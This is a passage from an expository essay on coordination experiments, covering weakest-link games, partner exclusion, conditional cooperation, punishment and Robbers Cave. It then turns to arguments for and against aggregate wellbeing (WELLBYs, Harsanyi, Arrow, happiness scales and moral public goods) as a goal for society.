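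Raising the bonus helped, but raising it to 14 worked no better than raising it to 8 or 10. Brandts concludes that the increase mattered mostly as a public signal that it was time for everyone to change. The employees' responses fit this conclusion. Among firms that had been stuck at zero, the lowest effort ten rounds later averaged about 16 hours where only one employee had immediately raised their effort by 20 hours or more, and 30 hours where all four had.

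According to Cooper and Brandts, in *A Change Would Do You Good*, temporary bonuses can bring permanent improvement, but their results are a little less encouraging. Ten firms had their bonus raised from 6 to 14 and then returned to 6. In eight of them, the lowest effort by any employee was above zero when the bonus was reduced. Over the next ten rounds, four of those eight kept or recovered that minimum, and the other four fell below it. In the firms that fell, one employee's reduction in effort led others to reduce theirs. In the two that recovered, the other employees maintained their effort until those who had reduced theirs raised it again.

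Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, then gave each firm a student manager, who could change the bonus and, in some versions, write to the employees. Of 86 firms, 77 were stuck at zero when the managers took over. Effort rose more when managers could send messages, and more still when employees could reply. The most useful replies were usually advice to the manager on how to approach the other employees. The managers' messages that worked best were simple. They asked for a particular number of hours, pointed out that everybody would gain, and said the pay was good, whether or not it was especially good.

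Profits were about 33 percent higher when managers asked for more effort, while a higher bonus slightly reduced profits because it cost more than it brought in. The managers chose their own words, so some of that difference may reflect better managers rather than better messages. The comparison between firms with and without messages is more reliable because the experimenters decided who could send them.

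A shared goal can serve the same purpose as the manager if somebody announces it to everyone at once. People then learn what to expect of one another, even if nobody's motives change. But these firms had four employees, and Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

### Choosing whom to work with

The most successful remedy let people choose their partners. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) ran 30 rounds of the original game at Maastricht University with groups of 8 and 24. In half of the versions, students also chose whom to deal with, and two students dealt with each other only if both agreed. A student's pay then depended on the lowest effort among their partners and on how many partners they had. At the same effort levels, a student with half as many partners earned half as much.

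| Groups of 8 | Fixed groups | Free choice of partners |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 |
| Average effort in round 1 | 5.66 | 5.99 |
| Average effort over all rounds | 4.00 | 6.85 |
| Average lowest effort over all rounds | 2.93 | 6.27 |

Students in the two versions began in almost the same way, but their results then diverged. Nine of the ten groups with free choice had a lowest effort of 7 within ten rounds. Even groups of 24 reached 7, although the theoretical benchmark predicted that everyone would end up at 1. The fixed groups of 8 did better than one would expect from Weber's table, since three of them coordinated on 7 for a dozen rounds. However, four fell almost to 1.

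Exclusion explains the difference. When a student made less effort than a partner, and the least of all that partner's contacts, the partner excluded them in the next round 38.5 percent of the time. Students who matched or exceeded their partner's effort were excluded 0.6 percent of the time. Most students excluded for low effort came back with higher effort, and by the later rounds exclusion was rare. Skyrms's models of stag hunters who choose their companions had given similar results.

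Dropping a partner lowered the excluder's immediate earnings in about half the cases, which means many students gave up money to hold others to a standard. *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version of the study, adds that the remedy worked even when exclusion did the excluded person no material harm.

This remedy isn't available for every problem. A country can restrict travel from places with poor disease control, but the farmers on Alexander's lake can't exclude a polluter from the water.

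### When people gain by holding back

In a social dilemma, unlike in all of these games, people can profit by letting the group down. Economists usually study such dilemmas with the common fund in which each dollar returns 40 cents to each of four members. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr used that fund in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). They gave 44 students 20 tokens each and had them fill in a table with the number they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. They then applied one randomly chosen member's table in each group, so a careless or boastful answer could cost real money.

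About 30 percent of the students gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though usually a bit less than the others' average. Another 14 percent raised their contributions as the others gave more, but only up to a point, and then lowered them.

The conditional cooperators behave as if they were in a stag hunt, willing to do their part but not to be the only one. Neither selfishness nor simple altruism explains this, because a selfish person would give nothing and a strong enough altruist would give everything, whatever the others did.

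This also helps explain why cooperation decays. Suppose three members of a group each give 80 percent of what the other three gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three each give 10 tokens in the first round, they each give about 5.3 in the second, 2.8 in the third and 1.5 in the fourth, even though none of them has become more selfish. Contributions in real groups fall more slowly, but in most such experiments people start by giving around half of their tokens and give much less by the tenth round.

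In a 2018 review of 17 replications, Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk again found conditional cooperation to be the most common pattern, but how to interpret it is less settled. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play the same game with computers. Players divided into the same types, even though a computer has no welfare to care about, and those who misunderstood the game gave more. Some apparent conditional goodwill is therefore probably confusion about how to earn the most.

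### What punishment changes

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the game. After seeing what each member had given, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Some groups kept the same four members throughout, while in other sessions the experimenters reshuffled the players every round.

| Average share of tokens given | Without punishment | With punishment |
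|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 19% | 58% |
| Same group throughout | 38% | 85% |

The result in the first row is more surprising, because a player who punishes a stranger pays for it now, while the benefit goes to whoever plays with the stranger next. A purely selfish player would never punish, and if everybody knew that, the threat would be empty. But enough people were willing to punish to make free-riding expensive. Conditional cooperators could then expect others to contribute more, which gave them a reason to keep contributing.

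Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money, which contribution rates don't count, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton showed in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) that groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not over 50 rounds, but not over ten.

People also don't always punish the right person. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities. In some, players often punished others who had contributed more than they did, perhaps as revenge for earlier punishment. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 6 of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Allowing punishment can therefore work well in one place and badly in another, depending on what people there think deserves it.

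### From paid games to societies

Experiments like these can isolate a cause. Van Huyck and his colleagues used the same payoffs for pairs and for large groups, so the difference in results came from the size of the group. This refutes the claim that people with a common interest will coordinate as soon as they see it. It doesn't show how often real societies fail to coordinate, because the experimenters removed most of what real groups rely on, such as conversation, reputation and the ability to choose members.

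The stakes were also modest. A student in the original experiment could typically earn about $6 to $35 for two hours, and nobody risked a job or a farm. Larger stakes could make people more careful to coordinate, or more afraid to go first.

The experiments also leave out the hardest part of many social problems, which is working out whether a change would benefit everyone. Players in the minimum-effort game all have the same table and can see that 7 is best for all of them. In a real dispute, people may disagree about this, and some may be right to think that the change would hurt them.

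Evidence from firms is more realistic than laboratory evidence but harder to interpret. Brandts cites Continental Airlines, which recovered in the mid-1990s after it introduced a company-wide incentive scheme for on-time arrivals. One late crew can delay many flights, so employees had a reason to work faster only if they expected colleagues elsewhere to do so too. This matches the laboratory result, but it is one company, and Brandts urges caution about applying results from one setting to the other.

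### The boys at Robbers Cave

Paid games between strangers also leave out hostility. The usual evidence that a common task can overcome hostility comes from a summer camp that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. He recruited 22 boys of about 11, all white, Protestant and middle-class, and split them into two groups that spent the first week apart. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles.

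Sherif's team then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys insulted one another, burned flags and raided cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films didn't help, and the meals turned into food fights. Next, the staff arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, a film cost more than one group could pay, and a truck that was to fetch food wouldn't start. Both groups joined in pulling the truck with their tug-of-war rope.

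After several such tasks, the share of Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles had risen from about 6 to 36 percent, and the share of Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers had risen from about 8 to 23 percent. Most of the boys' friends were still in their own group, but many boys asked for the two groups to go home on the same bus.

The psychologist Gina Perry went through Sherif's archives and interviewed surviving participants for *The Lost Boys* (2018). She found that he had tried a similar experiment in upstate New York in 1953 and abandoned it. The boys at that camp had made friends before the staff divided them into groups. The staff took belongings and damaged property so that each group would blame the other, but the boys stayed on good terms and began to suspect the adults. Sherif's published accounts said little about this camp. In Oklahoma he kept the groups apart from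 the start, and Perry argues that his staff steered the boys towards conflict.

Her criticism most weakens the claim that competition alone turns ordinary boys into enemies. The evidence for reconciliation is somewhat stronger, because the boys' friendship choices did change. But the same staff staged the emergencies, and they were hoping for that result. The study also had only one pair of groups, with no similar pair that went without the common tasks, so some of the hostility might have faded anyway.

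The tasks were also an easy kind of problem, because every boy wanted water and nobody gained if the truck stayed where it was. The tournament had been a distributive conflict, in which one group's prize was the other's loss, but Sherif had ended it before he gave the boys shared tasks.

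## Why choose aggregate wellbeing as the goal?

The boys at Robbers Cave didn't have to choose a common goal, because they all needed water. A society has many possible goals, including prosperity, health, equality and freedom, and they often conflict. In their textbook *Wellbeing: Science and Policy* (2023), the economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve argue that coherent decisions need one overarching goal, and that it should be people's wellbeing.

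### Why have only one goal?

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote about how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. The committee wanted this change to be fair and just, and to support employment, health and public engagement. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) points out that the committee did not formally define fairness or work out what to do if these aims conflict.

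A government with conflicting aims can do worse than it needs to. Suppose it closes a coal plant in one region, which prevents 50 deaths and eliminates 400 jobs. In another region it keeps a similar plant open, although closing it would have prevented 50 deaths and eliminated only 300 jobs. Doing the opposite in both places would have saved as many lives and 100 more jobs, even though each decision sounds defensible by itself.

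The government's mistake was to treat a life as worth at least 8 jobs in one region and at most 6 in the other. Using any one rate in both regions, such as 7 jobs to a life, would have prevented this, and the government could still have cared about jobs and lives for their own sake. Coherence therefore requires only consistent trade-offs, which is less than Layard and De Neve claim. A single goal adds a way to find the rate, by measuring how much wellbeing people lose when they lose a job and when they die.

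Layard and De Neve's reason for choosing wellbeing goes back to Aristotle. When people are asked why they want money or health, they can usually name something else it helps them to have. Aristotle thought this chain of reasons must end in a good life. In the 18th century, the philosopher Francis Hutcheson turned this idea into a goal for society, the greatest total happiness. Layard and De Neve want people to use that goal to compare situations, decide how to live and make policy, so they propose a shared goal in all three senses: an agreed test, a motive and a mandate.

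### From a formula to a WELLBY

Layard and De Neve begin with the formula that Hutcheson and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had in mind. If *W*ᵢ is the wellbeing of person *i*, social welfare is

*S* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₙ.

The formula treats everyone alike, and *S* rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Other formulas also have these two properties, so choosing the sum needs a further argument.

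Most decisions also affect the future. Layard and De Neve add up everyone's wellbeing across all years, but discount future wellbeing by 1.5 percent a year, so a point of wellbeing 50 years from now counts for about 0.48 of a point today. They discount only because the future is uncertain, not because they think later people matter less.

The choice of discount rate makes a large difference. At 3.5 percent, long the British government's standard rate, a benefit 50 years away counts for only 18 percent as much as the same benefit today. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, explain that this rate combined 0.5 percent for people's preference for having things sooner, 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, and 2 percent because the Treasury expected people to become richer. The 2 percent makes sense for money, since an extra pound matters less to a richer person. Health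 has had a rate of 1.5 percent, which leaves out the 2 percent.

Freeman and Groom advised the Treasury to drop the separate discount rate for health and convert health benefits into money before discounting them. If the money value of health rises by 2 percent a year, this gives almost the same answer as using the separate rate. The Treasury cut its main rate to 3 percent in November 2026, according to the University of York (2026).

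The practical unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| People helped | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Gain per person, for one year | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Total gain | 1,000 WELLBYs | 800 WELLBYs |
| Life satisfaction beforehand | 8 | 4 |
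| Total gain using square roots | 174 | 199 |

A is better on the simple sum, but the people it helps were already doing well. Many people think that a gain matters more if it goes to someone whose life is going badly, a view called prioritarianism. One way to apply it is to add up the square roots of people's wellbeing instead of the wellbeing itself. Moving someone from 4 to 4.1 then adds about 0.025, and moving someone from 8 to 8.5 adds about 0.087. B helps four times as many people, so it ranks higher. The same is true under any rule that counts a point for B's group as worth more than 1.25 points for A's.

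Layard and De Neve accept that science can't settle how much extra weight to give. They suggest starting with the simple sum and then checking whether other formulas change the answer.

Giving extra weight to unhappy people is different from giving extra weight to poor people. Under *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to judging spending proposals, officials can multiply a group's gains in money by (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3, after adjusting for household size. A pound for a group on half the median income then counts as £2.46. Bentham would not have objected, because a pound usually adds more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's. Prioritarians go further and give extra weight to unhappy people's gains in wellbeing.

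The Treasury's 2021 guidance also gives a WELLBY a monetary value of £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000, so programme A would be worth £13 million and B £10.4 million. The £10,000 figure comes from health policy, where the Treasury valued a year in full health at about £70,000 and treated it as worth 7 points. The £16,000 figure comes from research on how much extra income raises life satisfaction. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no update when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the guidance would change.

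### Harsanyi's two arguments for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for using a sum. In one of them, from 1953, you choose between societies without knowing who you will be. You have an equal chance of being each member, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi assumed that you would follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probability. You would therefore choose the society with the highest average utility. If every society has the same population, that society also has the highest total.

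The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and reached a different conclusion. He argued that people behind this "veil of ignorance" have no basis for assigning probabilities, equal or otherwise, to who they will be, and should protect themselves against the worst position in society. But if you had no idea who you would be, it would be extremely cautious to refuse any risk, however large the possible gain.

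Harsanyi's other argument, the aggregation theorem of 1955, needs no veil. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences follow it too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

Harsanyi proved from these assumptions that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. For example, suppose one policy gives Ann a utility of 8 and Ben 2, another gives Ann 2 and Ben 8, and a third gives them 5 each. If a coin toss decides between the two unequal policies, Ann and Ben each get 5 on average. Both are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and the equal policy, so by the third assumption society must be too. By the second assumption, society must value the coin toss at the average of the two unequal policies. If society ranks those two equally, it can't rank the equal policy above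 either of them.

Anyone who thinks 5 each is better must therefore reject at least one of the theorem's assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the second in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the only available kidney, and it would do each of them the same good. Under the second assumption, tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to Ann, although most people would find the coin fairer. The philosopher John Broome replied that unfair treatment can itself make Ben's life go worse, in which case the two procedures lead to different outcomes. This preserves the theorem by treating fairness as part of wellbeing, but a life satisfaction survey may not capture the effect of unfairness.

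The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. A society that gave Ann's utility double weight would still satisfy all three assumptions. To justify equal weights, you have to put everyone's utility on one scale and also assume that people matter equally.

The more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to add up WELLBYs, raised by Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is what Harsanyi's utilities measure. They describe choices between gambles and need not match points of life satisfaction. Suppose your life satisfaction is 5 and you would refuse a coin toss between 2 and 8. In Harsanyi's sense, your utility at 5 is higher than the average of your utilities at 2 and 8. If most people are like you, adding up their utilities gives extra weight to low life satisfaction, much as the square roots do. Harsanyi's arguments therefore support adding up utilities in his sense,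 but not necessarily WELLBYs.

Manski says economists have used both thought experiments, among other devices, to avoid dealing with the fact that people disagree about how society should combine everyone's interests. He wants economists to study people's actual views on this instead of assuming that everyone would agree under ideal conditions.

### Arrow's theorem, and what gets round it

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that seems to rule out any sensible measure of the common good. He considered rules that turn people's individual rankings of at least three options into one consistent ranking for society. He asked such a rule to meet four conditions:

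- It works for whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No rule meets all four. Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle, as in this example, where the numbers are wellbeing under each option:

| | Park | Clinic | Road |
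|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Cal | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **16** | **19** | **15** |

Ann and Cal prefer the park to the clinic, Ann and Ben prefer the clinic to the road, and Ben and Cal prefer the road to the park. So whichever one the town builds, a majority would prefer a different one.

The totals don't have this problem. The clinic has the highest total because it helps Ben a lot and leaves Ann and Cal only slightly worse off. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order in which people rank the options. The totals also use how much better one option is than another, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Once this information is allowed, adding up wellbeing satisfies the natural equivalents of Arrow's four conditions.

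But the information has to be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the gaps are meaningful, and also comparable between people. Suppose Ben exaggerates, and his wellbeing is really 8 with the clinic, 7.6 with the road and 7.5 with the park. He ranks the options as before, but now the park wins with a total of 20.5. To trust the totals, we have to know that one of Ben's points represents as much wellbeing as one of Ann's.

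### Can anyone compare two people's happiness?

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. He later retold a story about a Brahmin, a member of the highest Indian caste, who heard an official explain Bentham's principles. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable, a member of the lowest group. Robbins had no sympathy for this view, but he didn't think anyone could refute it by measurement.

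If Robbins is right, economists can't say whether it is better for two people to have $50,000 each or for one to have $20,000 and the other $80,000. Many turned instead to a test by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Economists often apply it by adding up what people would pay for a change. Manski discusses how this works for policing. Wealthy people can pay more for patrols, so moving officers from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones counts as an improvement. Economists who use the test this way are still comparing people, by how much money they have.

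On Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner accepts that nobody can measure utility precisely, but thinks the alternatives are no easier. If people have a natural right to bear arms, somebody has to decide whether it covers machine guns, artillery or truck bombs, and no measurement can settle that either. He adds that donors usually give to the poor and not to the rich, which would make no sense if we had no idea who gains more from a dollar. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but adding up WELLBYs still takes more information than defending a right, because it requires knowing how large every gain is and not just deciding where the right stops.

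### The trouble with happiness scales

Surveys now supply the numbers that Robbins thought were missing. But Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that these numbers prove less than they appear to, because answers on a scale rank levels of happiness without showing how far apart they are.

Suppose everyone in one town rates their happiness 6, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 7, for an average of 5.5. The first town looks happier. But if the step from 6 to 7 is three times as large as the others, each 7 should count as 9, and the second town's average rises to 6.5. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results in all of them by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible.

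Other researchers have tried to repair the damage:

- Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik calculated how unevenly people would have to use the scale for a result to reverse. For many of the standard findings, such as the harm from unemployment, they judged the necessary distortion implausible or found that none would do it.
- Le-Yu Chen and colleagues compared medians instead of averages. Stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle.
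- Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used the time people took to answer, since someone who answers quickly is probably not torn between two steps. Their evidence mostly supported the usual methods.
- Michael Plant argued that evenly spaced steps are the obvious way to read a numbered scale, so people who want others to understand them will settle on that reading, much as Schelling's players settle on whatever stands out.

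These replies make it reasonable to believe that unemployment makes people unhappy, but they give less support to adding up WELLBYs. A median can show which of two towns is happier, but calculating a total requires knowing whether half a point at 8 is five times as large as a tenth of a point at 4. Plant's argument addresses this, but it is a hypothesis about how people answer surveys. If a point low on the scale represents a larger difference in wellbeing than a point high on it, programme B could be better than A even without giving extra weight to the unhappy.

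### One person's loss and another's gain

Even if we could measure everyone's wellbeing perfectly, we would still have to decide whether to add it up. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding it up this way treats society as if it were one large person. If you go to the dentist, you suffer now and benefit later, but if a government makes Ben suffer so that Ann can benefit, the pain and the reward go to different people.

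Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, imagines two people, Lucky, who has a good life, and Unlucky, who has a poor one. We can give either a large gain to Lucky or a small gain to Unlucky. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, must help Lucky.

Prioritarians can choose Unlucky, but giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't remove Rawls's difficulty. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker, Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and suffers painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Suppose the shocks lower his wellbeing from 8 to 0 for an hour, and the interruption would lower each viewer's from 8 to 7.9. If we simply add up wellbeing, more than 80 viewers are enough to justify leaving Jones where he is. If we add up the square roots of wellbeing instead, which gives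 the worse off extra weight, it takes 160.

Defenders of adding can answer that governments make such choices all the time. When a government builds a road that more money could have made safer, it trades a few people's lives for small savings to many others. If it never let anyone suffer a large loss for the sake of small benefits to others, it could hardly build roads at all. This shows that we accept some trade-offs of this kind, but not that we should accept all of them, and most people would rescue Jones.

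### Is a good life one that feels good?

Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making friends while you were really floating in a tank. Many people refuse, which suggests they care about more than how life feels.

Layard and De Neve reverse the question, asking whether someone enjoying themselves in the machine would leave it for solitary confinement in a cell full of rats. Most people would presumably stay. But this only shows that experiences matter a great deal. Someone who values both pleasure and reality could sensibly refuse the machine when their life is tolerable but still prefer it to the cell.

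An experiment by Felipe De Brigard (2010) weakens Nozick's argument more. De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, and nearly half said they would rather stay. Some of the usual reluctance to plug in may therefore be a preference for whatever life people already have. Even so, about half chose to leave without knowing what their life outside would be like.

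People also get used to hardship. If someone's life satisfaction falls from 7 to 4 when she loses the use of her legs, but recovers to 6.5 three years later, her survey answers by then will make the injury look minor. Critics worry that a government guided by such answers would do too little for people who have learned to put up with a bad situation.

Layard and De Neve reply that rich people adapt too. Moving money from the rich to the poor helps the poor less than you might expect, but it also hurts the rich less, so the case for redistribution hardly changes. Layard and De Neve would also give priority to hardships that people don't get used to, such as mental illness, chronic pain and intolerable noise.

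That works for money if both groups adapt to a similar extent. It doesn't answer Sen's version of the objection, which is about people who have learned to want little. A woman whose family kept her out of school may give the same answer of 7 as a neighbour who went to university, because she never expected anything else, and the survey wouldn't show her disadvantage. A defender of wellbeing could say, perhaps rightly, that schooling would have raised her answer to 8, but most of us don't think her claim to an education depends on that.

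### Rights and the total

Suppose a law against a religious minority would lower the wellbeing of each of the minority's 1,000 members by 3 points and raise the wellbeing of each of 100,000 other people by 0.05 points. The minority would lose 3,000 points in total and the majority would gain 5,000. If only the total matters, the law seems to be an improvement.

Layard and De Neve discuss a more familiar example, in which you can stop a train from killing five people by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. They reply that we have to count the effects of making such acts acceptable, since everyone would then have reason to be afraid. They conclude that societies should teach moral rules and pass laws that protect people, especially minorities. In their view, legal rights are tools for promoting wellbeing.

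Bailey develops this reply with game theory. Whiff and Poof each didn't know what the other would do, and he argues that institutions solve this problem by giving people definite responsibilities. Utilitarians should therefore judge institutions by the wellbeing they produce, and he argues that the best ones would not demand the horrible acts that critics describe.

He is probably right about most real cases, since governments that persecute minorities seldom stop where they planned to. But his argument makes the minority's safety depend on a forecast. Someone who believes in rights would reject the persecution even if it stayed contained and the majority went on enjoying it.

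### Does it help to add more people?

Total wellbeing can grow because people are better off or because there are more of them. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 8 each have a total of 80 billion, while a hundred billion people at 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 100 billion. Judged by the total, the second world is better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons*.

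Using the average instead avoids this, but causes another problem. Suppose zero means a life just worth living, and everyone alive is so miserable that they are at minus 5. Adding a person at minus 4 would raise the average, although that person would have been better off never existing.

Layard and De Neve set aside any effect a policy has on the number of births. They do count the extra years when somebody lives longer, as long as those years are worth living. They maximise WELLBYs per person born, as health officials maximise years of healthy life. This is sensible for choosing between two hospital treatments, but it gives no guidance on whether a country should encourage larger families, and it leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out.

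Their approach also depends on which survey score marks the point at which life stops being worth living. If that score is 0, an extra year at 5 is worth 5 WELLBYs. If it is 2, the year is worth only 3, and a government should spend relatively less on prolonging lives and more on improving them.

### The main alternatives

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of what a country produces. It is much easier to measure than wellbeing, and Sumner considers it a fair guide in some areas, such as monetary policy. But GDP counts a dollar the same whoever gets it, and it leaves out clean air and time with your children unless somebody pays for them. Simon Kuznets, who developed the measure, warned against judging a nation's welfare by it. Manski notes that a leading economic model of climate change still weighs the cost of cutting emissions against lost world output, regardless of whose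 output it is.

Some people would always put the worst off first. In the strictest version, a government would reject a policy that raised the wellbeing of a million people from 4 to 8 if it lowered that of the least happy person from 2 to 1.9. This rule is usually inspired by Rawls, who applied it to things such as income and opportunities, not to happiness. A milder version tries to reduce the number of people below some acceptable level, but it gives no credit for helping people who remain below it. Prioritarian formulas avoid both results, and they rely on the same comparisons between people as the simple sum.

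Sen proposes looking instead at capabilities, the things people are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. On this view, the woman who never went to school is also worse off for lacking that opportunity, whether or not she misses it.

But there are many capabilities, so the coal plants raise the same problem as before. Martha Nussbaum lists ten central ones, including health, education in a broad sense and political participation, and holds that more of one can't make up for a shortfall in another. A government that can afford a clinic or a school, but not both, still has to choose. Sen deliberately left how to weigh capabilities against each other to public debate, so people who accept capabilities as their goal may still disagree about what to do.

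## What if people agree on only some of their goals?

A society that can't agree on one overarching goal can still agree on many specific goals, and it may be able to act on those. For example, people who disagree about whether society should aim for total wellbeing, capabilities or priority for the worst off are unlikely to settle their argument soon, but nearly all of them would like fewer children to die of malaria.

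### Altruists who want different things

Regan proved that people with a common aim can't face a prisoner's dilemma. Unselfish people whose aims differ can face one.

Suppose 100 donors each have one unit of money to give away. Each has a favourite cause that the others don't care about, such as restoring a particular chapel, and values a unit spent on it at 1. All of them also care about malaria, and each values a unit spent on that at 0.05, no matter who spends it.

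A donor who decides alone restores the chapel, because 1 is more than 0.05. If everyone does the same, each donor values the result at 1. If all 100 give to malaria instead, each values the result at 5. But a donor who switches back to the chapel while the other 99 keep giving to malaria values the result at 5.95. Switching back gains 1 and loses only 0.05, so each donor prefers to do it whatever the others do. This is a social dilemma with the same structure as the common fund, although none of the donors is selfish.

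*Doing good together*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns altruists against "single-player" thinking, which means treating everyone else's actions as fixed. That is good advice when other people will respond to what you do, but it doesn't help a donor whose gift to fight malaria would leave the other 99 gifts unchanged.

The gain from 1 to 5 assumes that the last unit given to malaria does as much good as the first, and that donors place no value on one another's favourite causes. If each donor instead values a unit spent on somebody else's favourite cause at 0.03, giving separately is worth 3.97 to each, and switching to malaria adds only about 1. If they value one another's causes at more than about 0.04 a unit, they do better by giving separately. But if they slightly dislike one another's causes, at minus 0.01 a unit, giving separately is worth only 0.01 to each, because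 the other 99 gifts almost cancel out the value of their own. Agreeing on malaria is then worth 500 times as much.

The other assumption fails when a charity can use only a limited amount of money at once. Peters (2017), in *Economic Design for Effective Altruism*, imagines two donors with $1 each and three charities that can each use $1. Both think A is the best, but one ranks B second and the other ranks C second. If both give to A, they waste a dollar. If each leaves A to the other, A gets nothing. A clearing house could collect their preferences and have each give 50 cents to A and 50 cents to their own second choice. But the donor who ranks B second could claim to prefer it to A, so that the other donor pays for all of A.

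### Moral public goods

The economist Milton Friedman described a similar problem in 1962. Poverty distressed him, so he would benefit from its relief no matter who paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to give if everyone else did, but give much less without that assurance.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, builds a larger argument on this. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. The paper argues that the more people share power, the more they can gain by paying for such goods together.

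In the donor example, if everyone gives to malaria, each donor gets 0.05 times the number of donors. Ten donors would get only 0.5 each, so they would do better giving to their own causes, which gets them 1 each. Twenty donors would do equally well either way, and 1,000 would get 50 each by giving to malaria.

Forethought's main example has ten billion people and $100 trillion. Someone who spends *x* dollars on necessities gets √*x* units of value from them. Each dollar they spend on a private project adds 0.025 units. Each dollar that anyone spends on the shared good gives every person five trillionths of a unit.

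| Who decides | Necessities | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler with all the money | $400 | The rest | $0 |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler stops buying necessities at $400, because after that a private project adds more per dollar. He never pays for the shared good, because each dollar spent on it is worth almost nothing to him. People who act separately make the same choice. But if ten billion people act together, each dollar a person gives comes with a dollar from everyone else. Those ten billion dollars of the shared good are worth 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project. With fewer than five billion people, even perfect cooperation would not fund the shared good.

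People gain from cooperating only when they agree partly. If each of the 100 donors valued malaria prevention at more than 1, they would all pay for it without a pact. If they valued it at less than 0.01, even 100 gifts to it would be worth less to a donor than one gift to the chapel. Between those two values, they gain most when they nearly agree.

### Who would make people pay?

Forethought prefers taxation by a government that answers to a large number of people. The 100 donors would all vote for a tax of one unit each to fight malaria, although none would give the money voluntarily. Real taxes also fall on people who don't value what the government buys, and a minority may pay for other people's causes while its own go unfunded.

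A voluntary contract would avoid this, but Forethought found that such contracts usually fail. One that needs everybody to sign will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90 percent, each person hopes to be among the other 10 percent. In a model with 1,000 people who value the shared good at 1 percent of their own projects, a contract of the second kind succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who would each pay $1 for something worth $900 to them, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, because hardly anyone expects their own signature to matter. The model covers only a single contract that everybody accepts or rejects at the same time. Contracts with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, might do better.

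Forethought also raises several objections to its own argument. One is that many people seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others. If people's preferences work this way, making a shared good cheaper through cooperation won't persuade them to spend more on it. This evidence is about private gifts, though, and people might vote differently on a tax that everybody has to pay.

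Sharing power can also reduce spending on the shared good if people want only a limited amount of money for themselves. Suppose each person has a private use for only one unit of money, and values a unit of the shared good 0.05 times as much as that private unit. A ruler with 100 units keeps one and spends 99 on the shared good. If ten people share the 100 units, each keeps one, which leaves 90 for the shared good. They wouldn't agree to give up those ten units too, because ten more units of the shared good would be worth only 0.5 to each person, less than the private unit each would lose.

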